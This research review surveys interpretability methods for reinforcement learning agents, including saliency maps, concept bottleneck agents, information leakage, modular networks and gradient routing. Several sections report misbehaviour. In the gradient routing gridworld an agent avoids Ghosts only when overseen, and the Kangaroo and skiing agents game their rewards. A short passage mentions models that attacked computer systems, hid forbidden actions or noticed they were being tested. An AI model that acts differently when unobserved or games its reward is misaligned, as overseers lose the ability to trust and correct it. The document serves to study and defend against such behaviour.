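Attention maps are a kind of saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a network. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims that researchers had made about the behavior of game-playing agents based on saliency maps. The researchers had reported further experiments for only three of the claims, and for none of the nine based on attention maps.

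Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, using versions of Atari games that let experimenters edit the state of play. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A popular explanation of how trained agents play is that they learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map highlighted the tunnel. The experimenters slid the bricks sideways to check whether the highlight would move with the tunnel, as it should if the agent recognized tunnels. The highlight faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right.

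The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game in which the player avoids enemies. The maps often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player's character. In the first test, the experimenters froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent did worse to varying degrees, usually because it died early, so it was relying on the display. But the maps looked much the same whether or not the agent was failing. In the second test, the experimenters moved enemies nearer to the player or farther away. The highlighting hardly changed, although the maps had seemed to highlight enemies that were close to the player.

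These experiments covered maps made by measuring gradients, blurring the image and masking objects, but not attention, so they don't refute the analysis of Box-World. An experimenter could test that analysis by following Atrey and colleagues' recommendation to state which concept is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned and what behavior should follow, and then change the game. For example, the experimenter could recolor a lock halfway through a level and check whether both the arrows and the agent's route change to match. The unfamiliar levels test the agent's skill, but not whether the arrows explain it.

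### Inputs with names

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that have much less freedom over what their numbers mean. These agents, called SCoBots ("successive concept bottleneck agents"), choose each action in three stages, and a person can read the output of each stage.

An object extractor first turns the latest game frames into a list of objects, with the type, position, previous position, size, color and orientation of each. In the main experiments, a tool called OCAtari supplied this list by reading the game's memory, so the agents did not have to detect objects in images.

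Fixed formulas then calculate relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds. If the agent's paddle is at height 100 and the ball at height 120, one formula gives a vertical distance of 20. The designers write these formulas in advance, and training can't change them.

Finally, an action selector picks the move. It starts as a small neural network with two layers of 64 units, trained on 20 million frames of play. An algorithm called VIPER then converts the network into a decision tree. In one frame of a skiing game, the tree selected a right turn because the horizontal distance to the left-hand flag was more than 15 pixels.

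The relations help keep the tree short. Each branch compares one number with one threshold, so a single branch can test whether the ball is lower than the paddle if the tree receives the difference between their heights. If it receives the two heights separately, it needs many branches to approximate the same comparison. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games. Neural networks, which can compute the differences themselves, did clearly worse in only one.

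This structure doesn't seem to reduce reward much. On most of the nine games, SCoBots scored about as well as, or better than, agents that learned from pixels with the same algorithm. In Pong, where the maximum score is 21, a SCoBot without expert guidance averaged 17.2, a pixel agent 16.4 and a human player 14.6.

### The enemy's paddle

Pong is a simple form of table tennis, so an agent should watch the ball. But when Delfosse and colleagues followed one of the SCoBot's decisions through its tree, they found that the decision depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the enemy's, and that the tree largely ignored the ball's position.

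Copying the enemy's paddle works because the game makes that paddle follow the ball up and down with a short delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded the positions of both every ten frames over 100,000 frames of random play. Their heights had a Pearson correlation of 99.6% and a Spearman rank correlation of 99.5%, so an agent that copies the paddle is nearly always in the right place. The researchers suggest that the paddle may be the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers on the screen. 'Follow the paddle' is still a shortcut, meaning that it relies on a cue that predicts reward in training but is not what the task is about.

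The pixel agents had the same fault. Importance maps, another form of saliency map, had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like sensible play. To check, the researchers hid the enemy's paddle but let it go on playing. The ball behaved exactly as before, so an agent that watched it would have had no trouble, but both the pixel agents and the SCoBots dropped to about the level of random play.

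The maps correctly highlighted the enemy's paddle, which did matter. But they had three bright spots and didn't show how the agent used each one, so people assumed it used them as a person would. The tree showed which quantity it compared, which left much less room for that assumption.

To repair the SCoBot, the researchers deleted the enemy from its list of objects before training. The new agent could play with the enemy hidden, and it scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, against 17.2 for the faulty one. Removing the fault did not lower the score, and nobody could have found it by looking at the score. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a SCoBot an extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball, and that agent also did not learn to rely on the enemy.

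### Kangaroo and skiing

In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. She also earns points for punching monkeys, and agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and do that. The fault lies in the reward, so deleting an input would not have fixed it. Instead, Delfosse and colleagues used the list of objects to write an additional reward for progress towards the joey, which favored moving up and moving left or right, depending on the floor. SCoBots with this reward completed the level in all of their tests, while pixel agents and unguided SCoBots did not.

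The kangaroo example is weaker evidence for structure than the Pong case, because anyone watching the game can see that the kangaroo isn't climbing without reading a decision tree. The extra reward also depends only on object positions, so the researchers could have given it to a pixel agent too, but they report only a comparison between a SCoBot with it and a pixel agent without it. The guided SCoBot averaged 4,050 points and the unguided one 2,777, so the unguided agent had not simply found the highest-scoring way to play.

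Readable quantities make it easy to write new rewards, but people can still write bad ones. In the skiing game, the player should pass between pairs of flags, and the researchers first added a reward based on the agent's distance from the two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags to collect this reward. The researchers had to add another reward for speed, after which the average score improved from −23,004 to −6,530, not far from the human score of −4,336.

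### How much of the credit belongs to the structure?

Object-based input did not prevent the Pong shortcut. The enemy's position was on the object list and predicted success, so the agents learned to rely on it, as the pixel agents had. The structure helped afterwards, because the tree led the researchers to suspect a specific problem and the object list made it simple to act on that suspicion. But they confirmed it by changing the game, and the same test would have revealed the shortcut in the pixel agents without any tree, if somebody had thought to run it. Once people knew about the shortcut, training a pixel agent with the enemy hidden might also have removed it.

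The result also depended on nearly perfect information about the objects. When Delfosse and colleagues deleted 5% of detections and added errors of a few pixels, they found a noticeable effect only in Kangaroo. But they ran this test on the neural networks, not on the trees that people would read.

Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, went further by building a SCoBot that learns to find objects in the image without labels. Its readable policy is a set of if-then rules instead of a tree. The table gives average scores over five episodes, with either the full set of named quantities or a smaller set.

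| Source of objects | Policy | Pong, full set | Pong, smaller set | Boxing, full set | Boxing, smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game memory | Network | 17.4 | 19.0 | 93.0 | 78.8 |
| Game memory | Rules | 4.8 | 15.0 | 91.2 | 67.2 |
| Learned from images | Network | 16.8 | 16.8 | 65.0 | 39.8 |
| Learned from images | Rules | −7.6 | 14.4 | 51.8 | 37.8 |

In Boxing, the agents with the full set scored lower when the objects were learned from images, by 28 points in one case and 39 in the other. In Pong, with the full set and learned objects, the network won comfortably but the rules extracted from it lost, so someone who studied those rules would learn rather little about the network. With the smaller set, the rules scored within 2.4 points of the network, so they may be a much better guide to it. Grandien and colleagues conclude that errors can build up from one stage to the next in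 a design with separate stages.

Someone also has to decide which quantities to keep. In the SCoBot experiments, the researchers chose them for each game themselves. Removing the enemy from Pong was an easy decision once they knew about the shortcut. In Boxing, they removed past positions and speeds, among other things, and the average score fell from 97.1 to 69.0.

Automatic selection might save work, but it could easily miss a fault like the one in Pong. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, search a bank of yes-or-no concepts for those that separate states in which the same action has different values. Their bank for Pong has 228 concepts, including some about the opponent's paddle. In the ordinary game, the paddle's height separates states almost as well as the ball's height does, so a rule based on expected reward is unlikely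 to reject it.

The people who found the Pong fault had built the agent and knew the game well. They did not compare how long separate groups took to find faults with and without the tree, so the experiment can't show how much faster the structure made the search, or whether an outsider would have noticed anything. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a thesis that uses concept bottlenecks, names studies with people as the most pressing need in this line of research.

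### When a concept carries more than its name

A reader can trust the names in a SCoBot's decision tree because fixed formulas calculate the named quantities from known positions. For example, the number called "vertical distance to the enemy" is the actual vertical distance. The fault in Pong arose because the agent used an accurately named quantity for the wrong purpose.

Many other agents use a neural network to produce the named quantities. The names may then mislead, because a quantity can also carry information not covered by its name, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a robot has a concept called "the door is open". When the door is open, its network outputs 0.97 if the battery is full and 0.93 if it is low. When the door is closed, the outputs are 0.07 and 0.03 respectively. A person who rounds these numbers will find the concept right every time, but the part of the robot that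 chooses actions can read the battery level from the second decimal place.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about other concepts from leakage about the final output, called task leakage. The definition of task leakage is

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat C_i$ the network's version of it and $Y$ the output. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the robot has four actions, one for each combination of door and battery, and all four combinations are equally likely, the true state of the door provides one bit of information about the action, but the network's number provides two.

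High accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of an image classifier whose concept "young" also encoded the name of a basketball team, which helped it predict the label "male". Leakage also undermines one of the main attractions of concept bottlenecks, that a person can correct an action by correcting the concept behind it. If someone sets the robot's door concept to exactly 1, the information about the battery disappears, and the robot may act worse even though the concept is now correct.

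*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by replacing a model's concepts with their true values, and treats a fall in accuracy as a sign of it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead compares a model's accuracy with the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts. Any surplus must come from information beyond the named concepts.

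Both tests come from supervised learning, where a model predicts labels. Little or no published work seems to measure leakage directly in a reinforcement learning agent, although several designs make it more or less likely. The concept policy models in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) can include a side channel that bypasses the concepts, in case the list of concepts is incomplete. A statistical step often removes only part of the correlation between the side channel and the concepts, because removing more tends to destabilize training. Zabounidis and colleagues expect the concepts to explain less as the side channel grows, but leave a full analysis to later work.

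Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, train teams of agents to learn their own concepts without labels. One of their training objectives rewards concepts from which a decoder can reconstruct everything the agent observed. This keeps the concepts tied to what the agent sees, but it also favours concepts that hold as much information as possible, so a short name given to a concept afterwards is unlikely to describe everything it contains.

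*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) does more to keep hidden information out of the concepts. The method trains the concept network on labeled examples and then freezes it while the agent learns to act, so training for reward can't add any. Raman and colleagues allow only yes-or-no values, so nothing can be hidden in decimal places. A network could still pass on a little information through the pattern of its mistakes.

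Most experiments on such agents test whether the concepts affect behavior. In *Prism* (2026), researchers overrode the concept that a Go-playing agent had assigned to a position, and the agent's move changed in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. This clearly shows that the agent used its concepts, but not what information they contained. Ye and colleagues added random errors to the concepts and found that the agent's reward rose as they restored the true values. Because they added the errors first, the true values would look good whether or not there was leakage. A better test would compare the true values with the agent's own unaltered predictions.

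Raman and colleagues corrected half of the concepts in agents whose concept networks had made genuine mistakes after a short training run. Reward rose substantially when the corrected concepts were well chosen. If the concepts had leaked heavily, the corrections would have tended to lower reward.

Ye and colleagues trained reference agents on the true concepts, so their results also allow a rough version of the surplus test. Their own agents earned nearly 100% of the reference reward in all five environments and showed no surplus. In Pong and CartPole, a surplus was impossible because the reference agents already had the highest possible scores. Boxing is more informative because the reference agent scored 86 out of a possible 100. An agent with useful hidden information could have scored higher, but theirs only matched the reference.

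## Do modular networks divide their work in ways people can read?

Named concepts make the inputs to a decision readable, but they don't show how the rest of the network uses them. That might be easier to understand if the network were made of parts with separate jobs, because a person could study one part at a time instead of thousands of weights.

If a designer trains a separate policy for each subtask, each policy's job is clear from the start. Within a single network, training determines how the parts divide the work, and experiments suggest that they seldom take on separate, recognizable jobs unless the designer adds something to the training to encourage it.

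### Wiring and jobs

The word "modular" has two meanings here. A network is structurally modular if the neurons in each part have strong links to each other and weak or no links to the rest. It is functionally modular if each part does one job, more or less independently of the others.

Network scientists usually measure structural modularity with the quantity

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

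where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between neurons $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ the total strength of neuron $i$'s links, and $m$ the total strength of all links. The factor $\delta$ is 1 if both neurons are in the same part and 0 if not. The subtracted term is the strength that random wiring would produce on average. With two equally connected parts, random wiring would put half of the link strength inside the parts. If all of it is inside, $Q$ is 0.5, and if a tenth of it crosses between them, $Q$ is 0.4.

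A network can have a high $Q$ without dividing its work sensibly. Suppose a robot should move towards a target, and the hidden neurons of its network form two parts with no links between them. The designer wants one part to handle left and right and the other to handle up and down, but each part might instead compute half of every score. If "move right" should score 4, each part contributes 2. $Q$ is still 0.5 for the hidden neurons, even though both parts do both jobs. Deleting one part would halve all the scores and leave the robot's choices unchanged. Training doesn't favor the division the designer wanted, since both arrangements earn the same reward.

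### Modules that don't specialize

In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested how often training gives each module its own part of the task. They used artificial supervised problems for which they knew the right division in advance. In the simplest, the network receives two numbers and a label that selects a rule, such as "twice the first number plus the second" or "the first number minus the second". The network has as many modules as rules, so ideally each module would learn a different rule.

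In an ordinary modular network, every module $m$ sees the whole input and produces an answer $\hat y_m$ and a confidence. The network turns the confidences into weights $p_m$ that sum to 1, and its output is

$$\hat y = \sum_m p_m\, \hat y_m$$

Mittal and colleagues compared this design with an undivided network, a version in which only the rule label could influence the weights, and a version in which they fixed the weights so that each rule had its own module. They trained about 20,000 models on problems with between 2 and 32 rules.

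The networks with fixed weights won most of the comparisons, and specialization helped most when there were many rules. Ordinary modular networks usually beat undivided ones, though often only slightly, and with few rules the undivided networks sometimes did better. Making modular networks choose modules using only the rule label helped somewhat, but they still performed clearly worse than the networks with fixed weights. A modular network can represent the perfect division and would perform better with it, but training on the task alone doesn't usually find it.

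The researchers measured two ways in which the division can go wrong. In collapse, some modules do little or nothing. For $R$ equally common rules, one measure of this is

$$C = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m)$$

where $p(m)$ is the average weight of module $m$. Poor specialization means that the choice of module reveals little about the rule in use:

$$S = 1 - \frac{I(m; r)}{\log R}$$

Here $I(m;r)$ is the mutual information between module and rule. Both measures are zero for a perfect division. Suppose there are four rules and four modules. Modules 1 and 2 handle one rule each, module 4 handles the other two, and module 3 is never active. Then $C$ is 1 and $S$ is 0.25. If the network picks modules at random, $C$ is 0 and $S$ is 1, so a network can use every module without any of them specializing. In the trained networks, both problems got worse as the number of rules increased.

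One possible cause is that the error signal reaching a module during training is proportional to its weight $p_m$, as the formula for the output implies. A module that starts with a small weight therefore learns slowly, so training does little to increase that weight.

These problems were much simpler than reinforcement learning, and the researchers didn't tune the training settings for each kind of network. But the modular networks had advantages that a real agent lacks: unlimited data, a label showing which rule applied, and exactly the right number of modules.

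### Experts in name

Large networks often contain a mixture of experts, a layer made of several smaller networks ("experts") and a learned mechanism that controls how much of the input each one gets. Nobody assigns the experts specialties.

Obando-Ceron, Sokar and colleagues added mixture-of-experts layers to agents that play Atari games in *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL* (2024). Reinforcement learning agents often get worse when their networks get bigger. In Rainbow, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, making one layer eight times as wide lowered the score across 20 games by around 40%, while going from one expert to eight there raised it by 20%. The researchers attributed the benefit largely to "structured sparsity", the division of one big layer into separate blocks.

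However, the two designs also differed in how they arranged the information from the screen. Like the relational agent in Box-World, these agents first turn the screen into a grid of positions, each with a list of numbers. Suppose the grid has 10 × 10 positions and 32 numbers at each. An ordinary agent flattens it into one list of 3,200 numbers. Obando-Ceron and colleagues instead cut it into tokens, in this case 100 lists of 32 numbers, and gave each expert weighted averages of the tokens.

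Several of the same researchers tested the design's components in a follow-up, *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL* (Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2024). They found that a single expert four times as wide did about as well as four experts on all 60 Atari games they tried. A simplified Rainbow with no experts also improved when it summed or averaged over tokens instead of flattening the grid. When the researchers scrambled the grid before dividing it into tokens, the agent did worse than with any other way of making tokens. Much of the gain therefore came from preserving the layout of the screen, which is a structured prior but not a modular one.

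Sokar and colleagues also looked for specialization. Each expert normally has a limited number of slots for tokens, which might force it to concentrate on certain types. When they gave every expert as many slots as there were tokens, the scores hardly changed. This is indirect evidence, because they measured the agent's score and not what each expert computed. But a single expert, which can't divide the work, did just as well as several. That result didn't extend to DQN, an older algorithm, where a single expert brought no significant improvement over the ordinary network and four experts brought only a limited one.

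### Making modules appear

If reward alone doesn't produce readable parts, a designer can change what training rewards. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, did this by making long connections expensive. They placed the neurons on an imaginary map, with one row for each layer, and added a penalty for every weight $w_{ij}$:

$$L = \lambda \sum_{i,j} \log\left((d_{ij} - d_s)\,\lvert w_{ij}\rvert + 1\right)$$

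Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two neurons on the map, $d_s$ is a constant that adjusts how much distance matters, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The logarithm penalizes a few strong links less than many weak ones. If $d_{ij} - d_s$ is 1, two weights of 1 add 1.39 to the penalty, while a single weight of 2 adds 1.10. The penalty also grows with distance. If $d_{ij} - d_s$ is 2, one weight of 1 adds 1.10 instead of 0.69.

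Two neurons that work well together might start far apart on the map, and the penalty would weaken a useful link. To avoid this, the method regularly takes the most strongly connected neurons in each layer and tries swapping each one with every other neuron in the layer. It keeps the swap that reduces the penalty most. A swap changes only the neurons' positions on the map, since their links move with them. The method also moves inputs and outputs, so the horizontal coordinates of objects ended up close to the actions "left" and "right". Without the distance term or the swaps, the networks were less modular.

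The penalty starts at zero and rises to full strength between 20% and 30% of the way through training. After 4 million frames, the researchers removed the weakest weights and neurons, then trained for another 2 million frames without the penalty.

They then needed a way to find the modules without relying on the eye. The Louvain algorithm, a standard tool for finding communities in networks, searches for the grouping with the highest $Q$. It handles layered neural networks badly, partly because each input typically connects to many neurons. Soligo and colleagues therefore grouped the other neurons first, and then added each input to the group with which it had the strongest links. They did this twice, once using the weights and once using the correlations between neurons' activity. Finally, they merged neighboring groups in the weight-based version for as long as this raised the score

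$$M = \text{isolation} + \text{alignment}$$

Isolation is the average share of a group's link strength that stays inside the group. Alignment measures how well the weight-based grouping matches the activity-based one, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is the level expected by chance. Merging raised isolation by 16.8% and alignment by 33.7% compared with the standard algorithm.

Alignment is a partial check on function. In the robot whose two parts each compute half of every score, neurons in different parts would be active at the same times, so grouping neurons by activity wouldn't separate the two parts, and alignment would be low.

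### Breaking a module to see what it does

The stronger test was to damage a module and see how the agent's behavior changed. Soligo and colleagues did this in three small grid worlds. The first two used a 4 × 4 grid. In the first, the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys, and in the second, it had to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. The third was a 3 × 3 × 2 version of the second. The policy networks had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Their input was a list of coordinates relative to the agent, so they didn't have to interpret images.

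The researchers tried to disable a module by setting all its parameters to −50, then recorded the agent's actions over 10,000 episodes. In one network for the three-dimensional world, this cut forward and backward moves by 83%. In one network for the key task, disabling a module cut up and down moves by 95%. In a less heavily penalized network for the same task, disabling one module cut up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other cut left and right moves by only 42%. The modules seemed to correspond to directions of travel.

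These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because if a module includes the output neurons for "up" and "down", filling it with large negative numbers will suppress those actions almost whatever the module normally computes. The rest of the network's behavior is more informative. In the obstacle worlds, the agent reached the goal less often with a module disabled, but the share of its actions that ended in failure didn't rise. The remaining modules apparently still handled their own directions well.

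Reversing the sign of every parameter in the module gives further evidence. With the module intact, up and down moves that ended an episode of the key task succeeded 37 times for every failure. The ratio of successes to failures fell to 9 to 1 when the researchers disabled the module and to 1 to 103 when they reversed its signs. A module that only switched vertical movement on and off would be unlikely to produce this reversal, so it must have carried information about which way to go.

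In the two obstacle worlds, return (here the same as the success rate) was lower at the point where modules appeared than in training without the penalty. The table shows the size of the fall.

| Task | Fall in return | Fall in number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 0.8% | 89% |
| Moving obstacles | 11.4% | 90.5% |
| Moving obstacles, three dimensions | 12.5% | 96.5% |

Training also took 17% longer on average, though the finished networks were far smaller.

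For safety, how performance declines matters more than how much it declines. As Soligo and colleagues strengthened the penalty in the obstacle worlds, the modules became completely independent, and the networks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles. Complete independence doesn't suit this task. An obstacle one square to the right blocks a move to the right, but an obstacle one square to the right and one square up does not. A module that receives only horizontal coordinates gets the same number, 1, in both cases. To tell them apart, it also needs the vertical coordinate, but the penalty discourages that connection. The network becomes easier to read partly because it leaves out connections that the agent needs to avoid collisions.

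Soligo and colleagues also trained a sparse network to play Pong. It formed a single module with strong links to the position of the opponent's paddle. The researchers knew what these links meant because Delfosse and colleagues had already reported this shortcut. When Soligo and colleagues removed the opponent from the input and retrained the agent, its performance fell only slightly.

The researchers acknowledge that all of this is a proof of concept. People already know that movement on a grid divides into directions, so they can easily recognize the modules. In a harder task, the network might divide the work in a way that nobody has a name for. The researchers suggest user studies as future work but didn't run any.

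### Assigning a job to a part

A designer can choose a job for each part of a network before training, rather than waiting for modules to form and then working out what they do. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) do this in *Gradient Routing* by controlling which part of the network learns from which experience.

A neural network normally learns by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error and adjusts every weight that contributed to it. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments. If a layer's output is $a$, the next layer receives

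$$x = \mu\, a + (1-\mu)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

where the mask $\mu$ is 1 for neurons that should learn from this example and 0 for those that should not. The function $\text{stop}$ returns the same number but tells the training program to treat it as a constant. So $x$ always equals $a$, and the network's immediate output doesn't change. Only the learning does.

Their reinforcement learning experiment used a 5 × 5 grid with two special squares, called Diamond and Ghost. An episode ended when the agent reached either one, or after 32 steps. The researchers wanted an agent that went to Diamond, but the training program could detect which square the agent had reached only if that square was under oversight. At the start of each episode, each square had a fixed probability, such as 10%, of being under oversight. The agent's input included which squares were under oversight.

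An obvious reward function gives −1 for reaching a Ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching any other special square, so reaching a Ghost without oversight earns as much as reaching a Diamond. The agent learned to avoid Ghosts under oversight and to go to nearby Ghosts otherwise. Choosing different numbers would not fix this, because the reward function must give both squares the same reward when there is no oversight.

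With gradient routing, the policy had two experts and a gating network that set the balance between them. When the agent reached a Diamond under oversight, the Diamond expert learned from the episode, the Ghost expert did not, and the gate learned to favor the Diamond expert. The reverse applied when the agent reached a Ghost under oversight. The whole network learned as usual from all other episodes. After training, the researchers switched off the Ghost expert.

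Cloud and colleagues tested the policies on 512 random grids. The steered agent did better than both practical alternatives when oversight was scarce, and it still achieved a useful return with only 1% of squares under oversight. At 5%, it performed about as well as the other methods did with six times as much oversight.

One of the rival agents learned only from episodes that ended under oversight, and it failed however long it trained. Those episodes contain no examples of how to behave without oversight. A shortage of data doesn't explain the failure, because a comparison agent that trained on equally little data, but could identify every final square, eventually learned the task.

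Cloud and colleagues propose an effect they call absorption to explain why gradient routing also works on unlabeled episodes, which the training program doesn't route. Labeled episodes make the Ghost expert good at reaching Ghosts. When an unlabeled episode ends at a Ghost, this expert already produces much of the behavior needed to get there, so the other expert has little left to learn. A few labels can then determine where the network stores a much broader behavior.

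The result is readable in a limited sense. A person knows which expert to switch off, but each expert is still an ordinary neural network, and a person can't tell from its label how it chooses a route. The method also doesn't guarantee that the Diamond expert will steer round a Ghost in its path. Cloud and colleagues add that the results are sensitive to the choice of masks and data, and that the method requires the policy to behave coherently after one part is removed, which won't be true in general.

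### Does any of this scale?

Cloud and colleagues also tried gradient routing on a language model with 700 million parameters, compared with 273,000 in the gridworld policy. They routed what the model learned about a set of 20 virology-related words into one region of the network, deleted that region, and repaired the general damage with a little ordinary training. They then tried to restore the lost knowledge by retraining on two virology texts. The model's prediction error on virology text was still 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for ordinary educational text. The gap was almost as large when they excluded the 20 words, so the deletion had affected more than those words.

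*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning on a model with 8 billion parameters, about 30,000 times the size of the gridworld policy. It addresses the same kind of problem, a reward that doesn't fully capture what the designers want. Scale is therefore no longer the main objection to assigning a behavior to a part of the network, but the designer still has to know in advance which behavior to isolate and recognize at least some examples of it.

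Explaining how a part works is much harder, and the main evidence from larger networks concerns language models, not agents that play games or control robots. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to exactly zero. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected components, that could still do the task. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary for their tasks, a higher standard than most claims about modules meet.

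A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looks at single weights. In an ordinary model, the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. The follow-up found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be understood individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. Like the distance penalty of Soligo and colleagues, this approach makes a network readable by removing connections. But a single weight is a very small part of a network, so explaining a complicated decision would still require combining a great many of them.

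Research on ordinary language models has moved away from such complete explanations. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms, by breaking the model into readable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers need tools to inspect their internal activity directly. Some models have also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

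In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, an example of the newer approach, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a further model to reconstruct the activity from the description. The descriptions helped auditors notice when a model internally represented that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. They capture some of the model's internal activity but don't identify which part does what.

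The change of direction is only weak evidence against modular design, because these teams mostly studied networks that nobody had built to be modular. Cammarata is more optimistic about ordinary networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early because flaws in older networks and weak tools misled them. In a preliminary check of one language model with 32 billion parameters, he estimated that about 90% of the neuron directions he examined had one main function. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on his essay, warns against comparing this estimate directly with an earlier figure of 1.7%.

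Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons in language models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. If Cammarata is right, designers may not need to give up any reward to get readable parts. His evidence comes from image and language models, though, and a small policy trained on one narrow task may be quite different.

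## How is interpretability measured, and which policies score best?

Researchers have described decision trees, short programs, sparse networks and modular networks as interpretable. Many judge interpretability by the type of policy or the number of parts it has, and a few test how well people understand it. These tests suggest that people can work out what a small tree will do in a given state more easily than what a neural network will do. There is much less evidence that reading a policy helps people work with it or notice that it is dangerous.

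### Judging a policy by its type or size

The cheapest way to support a claim of interpretability is to point to the type of policy. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) does this for programs that choose how to schedule jobs. One of its rules gives priority to the job with the most work remaining if

$$1.00 + 0.79\,LD - 0.84\,AM + 1.20\,AO - 0.84\,JD - 1.84\,ST > 0$$

Here $AO$ reflects how many operations are available, $ST$ reflects how much their durations vary, and the other three letters stand for other features of the schedule. A reader can see that more available operations make the rule more likely to apply. But the rule compares a weighted sum with a threshold, as a simple artificial neuron does, and writing the sum in a program doesn't make it easier to work out. The paper leaves tests with people to future work.

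Papers often claim interpretability without testing it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret statements in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must happen and when. None of the 25 reported an experiment in which anyone but its own authors tried to interpret the statements.

Other researchers count parameters, tree nodes or tree leaves (the end points that give an action). *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) counts leaves, and finds that pruning can remove some branches without an immediate loss of reward. It also acknowledges that only user studies can show whether the smaller trees are easier to understand.

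Counting a policy's parts is objective, but it leaves out how a person would use them. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) describes policies for driving in simulated highway traffic, including a tree with four leaves and 49 parameters and a neural network with 46 parameters. Despite the similar counts, a person tracing a decision through the tree follows one path and ignores the other leaves, whereas tracing any decision through the network requires nearly all of its parameters.

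Parameter counts are also poor indicators of safety. Over ten test drives, the 49-parameter tree made no unsafe lane changes, the 46-parameter network made 13, and a simpler 33-parameter tree made 30.

A useless policy can even get a perfect interpretability score. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) converted trained game agents into decision trees. One agent had learned to take the same action in every frame of Ms. Pac-Man, so its tree has a single leaf.

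### Timing a policy instead of counting its parts

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, looked for measures that would work for any type of policy without a user study. They split Lipton's idea of simulatability into two parts. They use the time a computer takes to choose a single action to measure how hard that action is to work out, and the policy's size in bytes to measure how hard the whole policy is to read.

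These measurements would be misleading on ordinary code, because software libraries do many multiplications at once, so a large network can run almost as fast as a small one. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy, rewriting it as plain Python that does one operation at a time. Before unfolding, policies of the same type got nearly the same scores regardless of how many parameters they had.

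One of their unfolded policies is for MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. If $x$ is the car's position and $v$ its velocity, the policy calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push left:}\quad & 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575\\
\text{don't push:}\quad & -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63\\
\text{push right:}\quad & -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054
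\end{aligned}$$

At $x = -0.5$ and $v = 0.01$ the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the policy pushes right. When the car moves the other way, at $v = -0.01$, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left. In both cases the policy pushes the way the car is already going, which builds up speed, and a person with a calculator could discover this in a few minutes.

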